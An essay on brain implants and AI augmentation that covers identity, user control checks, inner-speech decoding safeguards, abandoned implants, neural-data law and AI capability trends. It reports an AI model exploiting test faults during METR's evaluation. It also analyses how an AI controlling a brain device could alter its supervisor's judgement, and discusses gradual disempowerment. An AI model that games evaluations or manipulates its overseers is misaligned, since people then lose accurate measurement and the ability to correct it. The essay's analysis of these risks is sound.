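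In *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) present this view as an increasingly popular answer to the fear that AI in a brain implant would threaten the user's identity. Checketts (2023) objects that they never define the mind and too easily dismiss the permanent harm an untested device could do to it.

Even if the extended mind view is true, the objection could fail. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but suppose a company could rewrite it overnight. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the company is altering his mind and not just his property, which makes the intrusion worse. People also want control over parts of themselves, for example when they have a tremor or a bad habit. The extended mind view therefore gives a user a stronger claim against the maker of her implant. But it also counts against requiring her to review everything the device does,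 since nobody checks their own memory that way.

### Changing the judge

The argument from trust is that a person supervising an AI needs judgement the AI can't adjust. An AI that controls a device able to write to her brain might adjust that judgement, and her approval would then no longer show that the AI deserved it.

Suppose that half of an AI's proposals are good, and that the person reviewing them approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Then 82 per cent of what she approves is good. If stimulation alters her mood so that she approves 90 per cent of everything, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Her approval then no longer helps to distinguish good proposals from bad ones, although she feels as sure as before.

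Brain stimulation can change the state in which a person makes judgements, although present implants can't change a particular opinion on demand. Lyreskog and colleagues describe the "Dutch Patient", who had electrodes deep in his brain to treat Parkinson's disease. The stimulation made him manic and reckless, but without it he was disabled and depressed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They had reason to ask him when the stimulation wasn't affecting his judgement, though depression presumably affects judgement too.

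Artificial intelligence adds the ability to learn. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain implants, notes that adaptive stimulation for depression already adjusts circuits linked to mood in real time. A controller that keeps learning could drift unnoticed from the behaviour its designers tested. People also often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Lyreskog and colleagues describe how an AI that learned which reasons a user accepts could supply both the choice and the explanation. The user might be unable to tell whether she would have chosen differently without the AI.

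A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* sees no point in risking a brain link to AI, because people shouldn't let an AI they don't trust read and write their brains, and an AI that is trying to help will understand them perfectly well when they speak. This seems right for advanced AI that people need to supervise. The argument is weaker against an implant that restores touch by fixed rules, because its software doesn't choose how the user feels about anything. Chatbots can also change people's judgement without an implant, as the Claude study shows, but they leave a transcript that the user or someone else can read later.

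Perhaps the user would notice. The little evidence on how implants feel to their users is fairly encouraging. Lyreskog and colleagues discuss interviews by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) with six people whose implants warned them of likely epileptic seizures. "Patient 6" said the device was "like an alien at first" and then "became me". This patient felt more confident and better able to make decisions. But the device only gave warnings, and the patient still decided how to respond.

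A user's feeling of control is also a poor measure of how much control she has. In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues reported an experiment with a paralysed man whose implant let him move his hand. His sense of having caused the movement depended on whether the feedback matched what he had intended. If a copilot usually predicts the user's intentions correctly, its actions would therefore tend to feel like her own, even when it contributes more than she does. To know how much it contributed, she will need a record of what she asked for and what the software added.

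### Someone to answer for the act

When an augmented person causes harm, somebody has to be able to explain it, put it right and act differently next time. Software can't accept blame or pay compensation. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she could have foreseen and prevented, so it seems she must control everything her augmentation does.

This goes too far, because employers are responsible for staff they don't watch all day, and owners are responsible for their dogs. In these cases, someone identifiable is responsible and can reduce the risk without directing every action. The argument therefore supports matching responsibility to control, but is less useful for deciding how much control the user should have.

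Suppose a woman commands an AI agent through an implant, and the agent sends her employer an insulting email. If she dictated the email and approved it, she is responsible. If she only asked for a reply and the agent chose the words, much of the blame belongs to the agent's maker, who could have had the agent show her a draft. Blaming her instead would hold her responsible for a decision she didn't make and leave the maker with little reason to improve the agent.

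She may also struggle to explain her own part. Lyreskog and colleagues note that someone can't fully explain her reasoning if an AI nobody understands did some of it. They add that people routinely invent reasons for ordinary choices, and that others still hold them responsible. The comparison is partly fair, but no company designed her ordinary self-deception or could have prevented it.

### Privacy of thought

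*Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that biology has so far kept thoughts private, while homes and letters have needed legal protection. It cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany, who argues that people who know their thoughts can be observed will censor their thinking as well as their speech. If people need privacy to work out what they believe, and a device can reveal half-formed thoughts, the user should control what it records and who sees the recordings.

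How much this matters now depends on where the electrodes are. According to the essay, today's best speech implants read the brain's commands to the muscles and leave private thoughts untouched. That may be a little too reassuring because, as Jiang pointed out, the brain also prepares words that the user never says. Other researchers have used scans of higher brain areas to reconstruct the meaning of language that people heard or imagined, though participants could spoil the result by thinking about something else. The argument is therefore fairly weak against present implants for typing and cursor control, but it becomes stronger as decoding improves. A patient who can't speak may reasonably accept the risk, and according to the essay, withholding the technology from such patients isn't neutral either.

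Checketts thinks this account of autonomy is too narrow. Lyreskog and colleagues treat autonomy mainly as freedom from interference, he says, but people make decisions as members of families and societies. He asks whose idea of a good mind the software contains. His example is their discussion of using AI-driven implants to treat ADHD in children. He doubts that a child who thinks differently has a deficiency to correct, and suspects that parents would agree mainly to give the child an advantage. Privacy settings and an off switch wouldn't protect a child from that pressure.

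### Handing over one step at a time

Competition could make whole societies give up control without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this case in six claims, which reduce to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
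2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply ends that dependence.
3. Organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
4. Damage spreads, because firms that gain from replacing people use their money to influence law and culture.
5. People could therefore permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI tries to seize power.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. People can spend mainly because they can work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by their labour.

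Even modest competitive pressure can put AI in charge of an industry without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has people review its AI's decisions and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other skips the review and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the second firm is two and a half times as large as the first.

Augmentation could be part of this process. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win while their work reflects the AI's choices more than their human members' values, the augmented workers will themselves have handed control to AI. An employee who thinks over every suggestion may lose a promotion to a colleague who wears the earring. Both are free to take theirs off, but they would fall behind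 at work if they did. This weakens the argument that people delegate freely, because nobody chose the combined result of their separate decisions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, grants that ordinary people might lose power but argues that some people would probably keep it. When wages disappear, some people will still own capital that AI can invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and help them coordinate. The notes estimate that all humans losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

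Even if this is right, it is little comfort to anyone outside those few dozen. The notes' other challenge, which is harder to answer, is that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. They compare leaving decisions to humans at that point to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But people would first have to establish that the AI was well aligned, which would require unaltered judgement. They would also lose less from a mistake if they could reverse the handover.

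Jedlička doubts the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues for a different reason. In it, each change reinforces the next and meets almost no resistance, but real societies argue, organise and fight. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they empty a bank they think will fail, so fear of AI could change the course of events before AI itself does. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

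This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats disempowerment as inevitable. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself lists attachment to AI and lock-in among the forces at work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some people to notice and object. The disagreement is largely about whether people will object while they still have work, votes and skills to bargain with.

### Owners and dangerous users

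Companies could gain power over people more directly by owning the devices. People who depend on an AI tool already have to accept its maker's changes, and someone with an implant may need brain surgery to switch brands. If a few firms made the implants and most people needed one to keep a job, those firms would have power over most of the workforce. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* adds that a few firms might hold most of the world's brain recordings. They could use data from medical treatment to predict and influence what people buy, and employers or insurers might start to demand that data.

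About a hundred people have implants today and no healthy person depends on one, so none of this describes the present. The prospect is mainly a reason to settle the terms early. Public ownership would not remove the problem, because the state would then hold the same power. According to the essay, both the United States and China already treat brain interfaces as technology with military uses.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise a different objection, that human control is no safeguard if the humans are dangerous. In a 2008 paper, they argued that it is easier to cause great harm than to do great good, that science keeps giving more people the means of mass killing, and that cognitive enhancement would speed this up. They concluded that people need moral enhancement too.

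A simple calculation supports the worry. Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if she knew how to make one. If a thousand people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 0.1 per cent. If augmentation gives the skill to a million people, the chance is 63 per cent. The danger isn't specific to augmentation, since AI may well spread such skills faster than any implant, but making people more capable would add to it. *We have to Upgrade* argues that humans should become superintelligent, but it also warns that "awful" people would do more damage with more power, and it calls for greater wisdom along with greater intelligence.

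This is a good objection to relying on user control alone. An off switch protects the user from her device but doesn't stop her from using it to harm others. Preventing that takes collective control, such as laws about who may make dangerous materials, which apply to people whether or not they are augmented.

In a 2012 paper, Persson and Savulescu imagined something much stronger, a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intentions of anyone about to do something terrible. People would otherwise remain free. But the argument from trust is a warning against exactly this kind of power, and the machine would have it over everyone at once. People whose minds it could change would also be poorly placed to judge whether it was working properly.

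Augmented people could also dominate everyone else without breaking any law, by winning the best jobs and then the elections. User control may even make this easier, since it lets augmented people use their advantage as they like. People without augmentation therefore need a say in the rules, and they are more likely to get one while they are still the majority.

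## Keeping control in practice: design, upkeep and law

To find out whether a device gives users the control its maker promises, buyers need tests that the device could fail. Real cases also suggest expanding the earlier definition of user control to include the power to refuse an update and to keep one's own data.

### Seven checks

The numbers in these tests are judgements, and a buyer can tighten them.

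| The user can | Test | Safeguard | How the safeguard fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start it | In a week of ordinary use, it never acts before she turns it on | A start signal she is unlikely to give by accident | It reacts to something else, or misses the signal | Output she didn't ask for, or repeated attempts to start |
| Stop it at once | It stops within a second, 100 times out of 100, with the network off | A switch that works without the decoder | She can't reach it, or the software has to approve it | In a drill or, without one, in an emergency |
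| See what it did | For ten actions picked from last week, she can find what she signalled and what the software added | A log that the maker can't edit | The log records the result but leaves out the software's share | Every entry looks like her own choice |
| Correct it | Fixing a mistake takes less time than starting again | A confirmation step before anything that is hard to undo | She approves without reading | She corrects less, while other people complain more |
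| Refuse an update | The device works as before for a year after she says no | A saved earlier version, and separate security fixes | The maker ends support for the old version | Features disappear after a refusal |
| Keep her data | She can copy all her recordings in a usable format and make the maker delete its own | Storage on her own equipment | Copies survive with the maker's partners | Often only in a leak or a lawsuit |
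| Leave for good | Someone outside the company holds money for removal and later care | A fund that the maker pays into before surgery | The fund is too small, or nobody makes the parts | Unanswered calls and missing spares |

Someone other than the maker should run these tests, then repeat them without access to the maker's servers, because the device will have to work without them if the company closes. To test the log harder than the rest, the tester should include some requests that the software will probably guess wrong and check whether the log records that it guessed.

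What a stop command should do depends on the device. If an implant only reads signals, the command should end all output from it. If the implant stimulates the brain to treat tremor or depression, a sudden stop could harm the user, so the command should return it to fixed settings that her doctors have already tried. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends this kind of fallback. A paralysed user also needs a stop command she can give without her hands.

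### A password for thoughts

The first check is particularly hard for speech implants, because many people talk to themselves silently for much of the day. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied how much of this inner speech an implant picks up and how to keep the implant from outputting it. Their four participants, including Casey Harrell, had Utah arrays in the motor cortex.

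When participants imagined saying a word, the arrays recorded a pattern of activity that closely resembled the one for trying to say it aloud, but was weaker, at about half the size in one participant. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while software decoded them live. With a 50-word vocabulary, the software got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the three also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent. A decoder trained only on attempted speech still did better than chance on imagined sentences, so an ordinary speech implant could leak some inner speech that its user never meant to send.

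Decoders picked up some inner speech even when participants hadn't been asked to produce it. Two participants silently counted coloured shapes in a grid, and a decoder limited to the numbers one to twenty produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The researchers also asked them to think about things like a favourite film quote. For Harrell, the decoder produced an average of 22 words in response to these prompts, compared with 6 when he tried to clear his mind. The output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched anyone's thoughts.

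Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first is for people who use the implant by attempting to speak. The researchers trained the software on recordings of both attempted and imagined sentences, but labeled every imagined sentence as silence. The software can learn the difference because attempted speech comes with a signal, roughly the intention to move, that imagined speech lacks. In tests on recordings, this training effectively stopped the software from responding to imagined speech and left its accuracy on attempted speech about the same. The researchers had not yet tried it in live use.

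The second safeguard is for people who would rather use inner speech, which tires them less. The device produces no output until the user thinks the phrase "chittychittybangbang", which few people think by accident. A woman with ALS, known in the study as T12, imagined 40 sentences preceded by this password and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials, or 98.75 per cent (confidence interval 93.2 to 99.97).

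This is a good first result, though it comes from one person on one day. The password worked far better than the decoder behind it, which got 43 per cent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. T12 was also imagining set sentences on cue, half of them with the password, whereas at home hardly any of her thoughts would begin with it. If a user had 1,000 separate bits of inner speech in a day and the lock opened by mistake once in 80 times, 12 or 13 of them would be decoded. The one error in the test may have been a failure to open, so the true rate of mistaken openings could be much lower, but 80 trials are too few to tell.

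The password lock protects the user from accidents, but even a more accurate one wouldn't stop a maker, an employer or an intruder from changing the software to store what it now throws away. This is possible because the software has to decode everything to detect the password, and then suppress the output.

### Where the signals go and which software runs

The most direct protection against that is to decode the signals on equipment the user owns. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends this, along with encryption of any raw brain data that leaves the device. Harrell's home system shows that speech decoding doesn't need a company's data centre. With local processing, the implant can also keep working when the maker's servers are down. But the user has to carry or house the computers, and may get a smaller language model that makes more mistakes.

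A buyer can test whether the device decodes locally by disconnecting it from the internet for a day and checking that it still works. It could still be saving recordings to send later, so the buyer should also measure what it transmits after reconnecting. Local decoding protects the signals, but if the user dictates a request to an AI agent in a data centre, the agent's owner still receives the request.

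Implants need updates because makers find faults after selling them, and the implant has to check that each update is genuine. It can do this with a digital signature. The maker signs the software with a secret key, and the implant uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. But a valid signature doesn't show that the update is good for the user, because the maker could sign one that sends the user's recordings to an advertiser.

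She therefore needs to be able to refuse updates. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* calls for a log of every update, independent audits, and a way to restore the last version that worked. Restoring an old version can be dangerous, though, if it has a known security hole. A maker can reduce this conflict by releasing security fixes separately from changes to decoding or stimulation, so the user can accept the fixes and refuse the changes.

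An intruder who got into the device could steal recordings, switch it off or take over its stimulation. Researchers call the last of these "brainjacking" and have discussed it mainly for deep brain stimulators. Since 2023, US law has required companies that apply to sell an internet-capable medical device to submit a plan for finding and fixing security faults and a list of the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on device cybersecurity also covers authentication, encryption, logs of suspicious events and recovery after an attack. These requirements are sensible, but a device could meet all of them without letting its user refuse anything. They also depend on the maker, so they offer little protection once it has closed.

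Some people, including Buterin, want open designs for this reason. If a company publishes its software and circuit diagrams, outsiders can look for faults and check its privacy claims, and another company could repair the devices later. The objection that attackers can read the designs too is fairly weak, because they can take a device apart anyway, and a well-designed system stays secure as long as its keys are secret. A more serious danger is that a user or an amateur will alter the stimulation and hurt someone, but this hardly applies to implants that only read brain activity.

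The best argument against openness is financial. Investors may not pay for years of trials if competitors can copy the result, and a company without money can't maintain its implants. One compromise is for the maker to deposit its designs, software and signing keys with an independent body, which releases them to a qualified repairer if support ends. The deposit has to include the keys because the implants would otherwise reject any repair the company hadn't signed.

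A device's design can be open without its users' brain recordings being public. The data page for *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* lists 10.8 gigabytes of participants' brain recordings, which Kunz and colleagues published so that other scientists can check the work. The files include the counting and memory tasks, but none is named for the task in which participants thought freely. Nobody can take back a public recording, and future decoders may extract more from it. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on brain data, asked The Colorado Sun (2025) what a company could read in five years from data it collects today.

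### When the maker stops answering

Second Sight Medical Products, a Los Angeles company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people who had gone blind from an inherited disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor that the user carried, and electrodes on the retina turned the images into patches of light and dark. More than 350 people received the implant.

In 2019, Second Sight wrote to Argus II users that it would phase out the device to concentrate on a brain implant for blindness. It promised to keep its customer service and rehabilitation specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*. In 2020, the company nearly went bankrupt. One user, Ross Doerr, said it never contacted its patients about this. Another user, Jeroen Perk, said he had "no vision, no Argus, and no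 support from Second Sight" after his processor broke that November, according to Patient Safety Learning.

The company then recovered financially. BioEdge reports that it raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021. In February 2022, it was planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants, and Fierce Biotech reported that repairs and upgrades were no longer available. IEEE Spectrum had just published an investigation. In an excerpt reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight's Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, Barbara Campbell describes changing trains in New York when her implant beeped and shut down after four years of use. Doerr told Science Friday that users of equipment for disabled people learn that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

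A contract would have helped more than a letter, because it could have obliged Second Sight, and any company that merged with it, to keep spare parts and technicians for a fixed number of years. Perk's broken processor was outside his body, so a spare might have restored his vision. The company could also have paid into a fund that creditors couldn't claim. The $57.5 million comes to about $164,000 per user, so setting aside a tenth would have provided about $16,000 each for spares and repairs. Investors might have offered less money if the company had owed its users so much. A technical standard for the link between implant and processor would have let another manufacturer make replacements.

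In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks how much responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. Whatever the answer, the company needs to set aside money for support before the operation, because afterwards the people who need that support have the least power to demand it.

Unlike Second Sight's users, who kept their implants but lost support for them, Rita Leggett lost the implant itself. Doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy at three. She had violent, unpredictable seizures and couldn't go to the supermarket alone, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She then joined an Australian trial of a device made by the American company NeuroVista. The device warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine or get somewhere safe.

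She lived happily with it for three years. "We became one," she says in the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* But in 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money after spending $70 million on the device and the trial, and that the implant would have to come out. She wanted to keep it, and she and her husband reportedly offered to remortgage their house to buy it.

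Accounts of the removal differ in emphasis. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, write that the removal "robbed" her of abilities the device had given her, and they ask whether it raises human rights issues. Others stress that she consented and that the doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could. If its battery had run out, a lead had broken or the wound had become infected, the company wouldn't have been there to help. Both accounts can be true, since she agreed to the operation only because the alternative was an unsupported device in her head.

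A legal right to refuse removal would therefore have helped her little without somebody to maintain the implant. Money for upkeep would have helped more. If NeuroVista had put 5 per cent of its $70 million into a trust at the start, each of the trial's 15 participants would have had about $233,000 for follow-up care. This might have kept her device working for years, though probably not for life, since nobody was making new parts. A contract could also have given her hospital the designs and the right to service the device.

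The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which guides medical research around the world, already sets an ethical standard for this. Under it, sponsors should arrange before a trial for participants to keep a treatment that helps them. But a bankrupt sponsor can't keep that promise unless someone else holds the money. Leggett's case also broadens the seventh check, which has to protect people from being made to leave as well as let them leave.

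### What the law requires

None of the following rules would require a maker to pass all seven checks. Most of them address just one check, the protection of brain data.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | Respect for mental integrity; legal protection for brain activity and data | No specific test for any check; the Emotiv ruling dealt mainly with data |
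| UNESCO's recommendation | Adopted November 2025; not binding | Voluntary use, with consent and a way to opt out | Enforcement of every check |
| Six US state laws | Five in force; Delaware's starts on 1 January 2027 | Mostly consent and limits on the use or sale of neural data | Nearly everything except data |
| MIND Act (US federal bill) | Introduced September 2025; not law | A government study of neural data | All seven |
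| China's rules | Device guidelines issued in mid-2026; general privacy law in force since 2021 | Standards for medical devices; consent for sensitive data | Consumer devices, under the guidelines; support after a maker fails |

Chile's amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and leaves the details to ordinary legislation. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the first case. The American company Emotiv had sold him a headset that records brain activity through the scalp. Under his free licence, Emotiv stored the recordings on its own servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence.

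In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. It held that using a person's brain data for research requires specific consent, even if the company removes the person's name. Deletion didn't give Girardi the copy of his data that he had been unable to export. Chilean rulings bind only the parties, so another user would have to bring a separate case.

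UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has produced the broadest set of rules, in a recommendation on neurotechnology. According to a UNESCO guide, it covers recordings of the nervous system as well as eye movements, heart rate and other data that can reveal a person's mental state. Under the recommendation, consumer devices should have a simple way to opt out. Employers should introduce neurotechnology only with the agreement of workers and their representatives, and each worker should be free to withdraw at any time. Healthy children shouldn't use neurotechnology to improve their performance.

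Under UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, states should prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use the technology for enhancement, and should decide which kinds of enhancement are acceptable, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Such rules are a form of collective control that an off switch can't replace. The recommendation isn't binding, but it may influence later laws. The European Union's AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's earlier recommendation on artificial intelligence, according to Inside Privacy.

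In the United States, Colorado passed the first state law on neural data in 2024, and California soon followed. Connecticut and Montana joined them in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware this year. Montana's law is the most extensive of the first four, with detailed consent rules for collection, research, marketing and disclosure, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Delaware will let a company sell neural data only if the consumer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for something they asked for. The company must keep a record of that consent for five years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains.

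The states define neural data differently, a problem the same organisation examines in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*. Connecticut's definition covers only the brain and spinal cord, while California's and Montana's also include the nerves in the rest of the body. A wristband that reads nerve signals could therefore fall under the law in Montana but not in Connecticut. Colorado protects neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A company that wants to know what its users are thinking may not need to use it that way.

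Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data is not enough to protect the mind. This seems right even if privacy is the only concern, since a year of messages to a chatbot may reveal more than a year of scalp recordings. Protecting neural data does even less for the other checks. The Colorado Sun notes that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data and don't regulate the algorithms that use it, so a copilot that overrides its user's cursor movements could comply with all three.

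The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) comes closest to covering the rest. It recognises a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology and to choose how to do so, which sounds like a right to stop using it. It also recognises protection from unauthorised manipulation of the brain. But it defines none of these terms and sets no penalties. A state council has until 15 January 2027 to recommend definitions and further protections.

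The next dispute is about the workplace. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes companies, lawmakers and unions in California competing to shape how others can use brain data. In *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, published in November, the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that the state was breaking new ground in regulating the collection of neural data in AI workplace surveillance. Such rules matter because a device could pass all seven checks at home and still leave an employee with no real choice at work.

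The United States has no general federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data. It could therefore pursue a company that broke its own privacy promises. The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, would require the FTC to study the gaps in protection and report within a year. It would also require the White House science office to issue guidance on how federal agencies use the technology, but it would give users no new rights. The bill was still in a Senate committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass it.

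China regulates these devices mainly as medical products. Qian reports that its drug regulator issued two guidelines in mid-2026 that define a BCI medical device for the first time and set minimum requirements. Such guidelines set out what manufacturers must show before they sell a device. This may make implants safer, but it gives patients no power over updates. China's general privacy law gives people the right to copy and delete their personal data, and requires separate consent for sensitive data. In 2024, the science ministry published ethical guidance for BCI research that calls for informed consent and ethics reviews.

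The largest gap in the law is upkeep. Legislators could start to fill it by requiring a company to pay into a protected fund, deposit its designs and keys, and name a repairer before it sells an implant. The rule would also benefit people with pacemakers and hearing implants, so legislators wouldn't have to wait until healthy people wanted brain implants.

### The checks applied to one device

The system that T12 used to test the thought password is a useful example because Kunz and colleagues describe in detail how it works. They built it as a laboratory prototype to answer scientific questions, so nobody should expect it to pass every check. A company that turned it into a product, however, would have to fix each of the weaknesses below.

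| Check | What T12's system did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start it | The password worked in 79 of 80 trials, but a researcher had to connect the cable and begin the session | Partly passed |
| Stop it at once | Output stayed off unless a sentence began with the password; a separate computer started and stopped the task | Not tested as something she could do herself |
| See what it did | It showed the decoded words, but not which of them the language model had guessed | Partly passed |
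| Correct it | It got 43 per cent of words wrong, and the test included no step for correcting them | Failed |
| Refuse an update | Researchers retrained the decoder; as a volunteer, she could decline a session but not choose a version | Partly passed |
| Keep her data | The recordings are public, so she can have a copy, but nobody can recall the copies that others have made | Copying passed, deletion failed |
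| Leave for good | She could withdraw from the trial, but removing the arrays would take another operation | Depends on who pays for surgery and later care |

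## Can augmentation keep pace with AI?

A device could pass all seven checks and still leave its user further behind AI every year. People who want augmentation to keep pace with AI therefore need to compare how fast the two are improving.

### How fast each side is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which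 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours (confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was 3.1 hours. In METR's current fit, the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. The doubling time depends on the start date, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. If the 129-day pace has held since April, the best public models now have a horizon of about 64 hours, or eight working days.

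Nobody can confirm that with the old test, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5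 are now rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much harder for AI than these tests. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the start of September. Naam finds this 133 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's own research work, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes. He also thinks the real horizon is growing much more slowly.

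OpenAI's data support Naam more on the level of AI performance than on its pace of growth. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). In both months, success was about 10 points lower for tasks twice as long. A rise of 22 or 23 points therefore equals about two doublings of task length in seven months, slightly faster than METR's trend. This calculation is rough because it uses only two bands of estimated task lengths, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work in October. Naam's slower growth rate is for 80 per cent success, so both rates could be right.

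*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by reanalysing METR's data. Errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

For brains, the longest record of progress is the number of neurons scientists can monitor at once. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed experiments published since the 1950s and found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years. It has since grown faster with imaging than with electrodes. Misha Ahrens and colleagues imaged more than 80 per cent of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish in 2013, and Jeffrey Demas and colleagues imaged about a million in a mouse in 2021, a doubling about every two years. But the method isn't an option for people,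 because it relies on genetically modifying the animals so that their neurons glow when active, and on giving the microscope a clear view of the brain.

The number of people with implants is small and its growth is uncertain. Long-term trials had included 67 people up to 2023, and the total is now about a hundred, which implies a doubling time of roughly five years. Neuralink's total alone rose from 21 people in January to more than 30 in November, a rate that would double it in under 20 months.

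| Quantity | Recent value | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 17.4 hours (April 2026) | 129 days |
| Neurons recorded at once, mostly with electrodes | A few thousand, in animals | 7.4 years, measured up to 2011 |
| Neurons imaged at once | About 1 million, in a mouse (2021) | About 2 years |
| People with long-term implants | About 100 | About 5 years |
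| Speed of speech implants | 75 words a minute (October 2026) | Over 10 years |

Dividing one of these rates by another would be a mistake because they measure different things. A time horizon measures what an AI can do, while a neuron count measures an implant's input, and doubling it may not make the user more capable. The number of people with implants measures adoption, and giving a thousand more people cursor control would not make any of them better at reasoning. The closest measure of what implants let people do is the speed of speech, which rose from 62 words a minute in 2023 to 75 this year, although the newer system also makes far fewer mistakes.

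The comparison is still useful for planning. Neuralink's device has about a thousand electrodes, and Benson-Tilsen estimated that a large effect would take more than a million connections. Going from a thousand to a million takes ten doublings, or 74 years at the historical rate. Engineers with enough money could easily beat that rate, since adding electrodes to a chip is partly a manufacturing problem. But a plan that needs a million connections by 2030 depends on much faster growth than in the past. The table also has no row for how much implants improve thinking in healthy people, because nobody has measured such a gain or how fast it grows.

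### How long a one-off gain lasts

Suppose that a person and an AI are equally good at something, and the AI's ability doubles every *d* months. An augmentation then multiplies the person's ability by *k*, once. The AI catches up when it has also improved *k* times, so the augmentation buys

time = *d* × log₂ *k*

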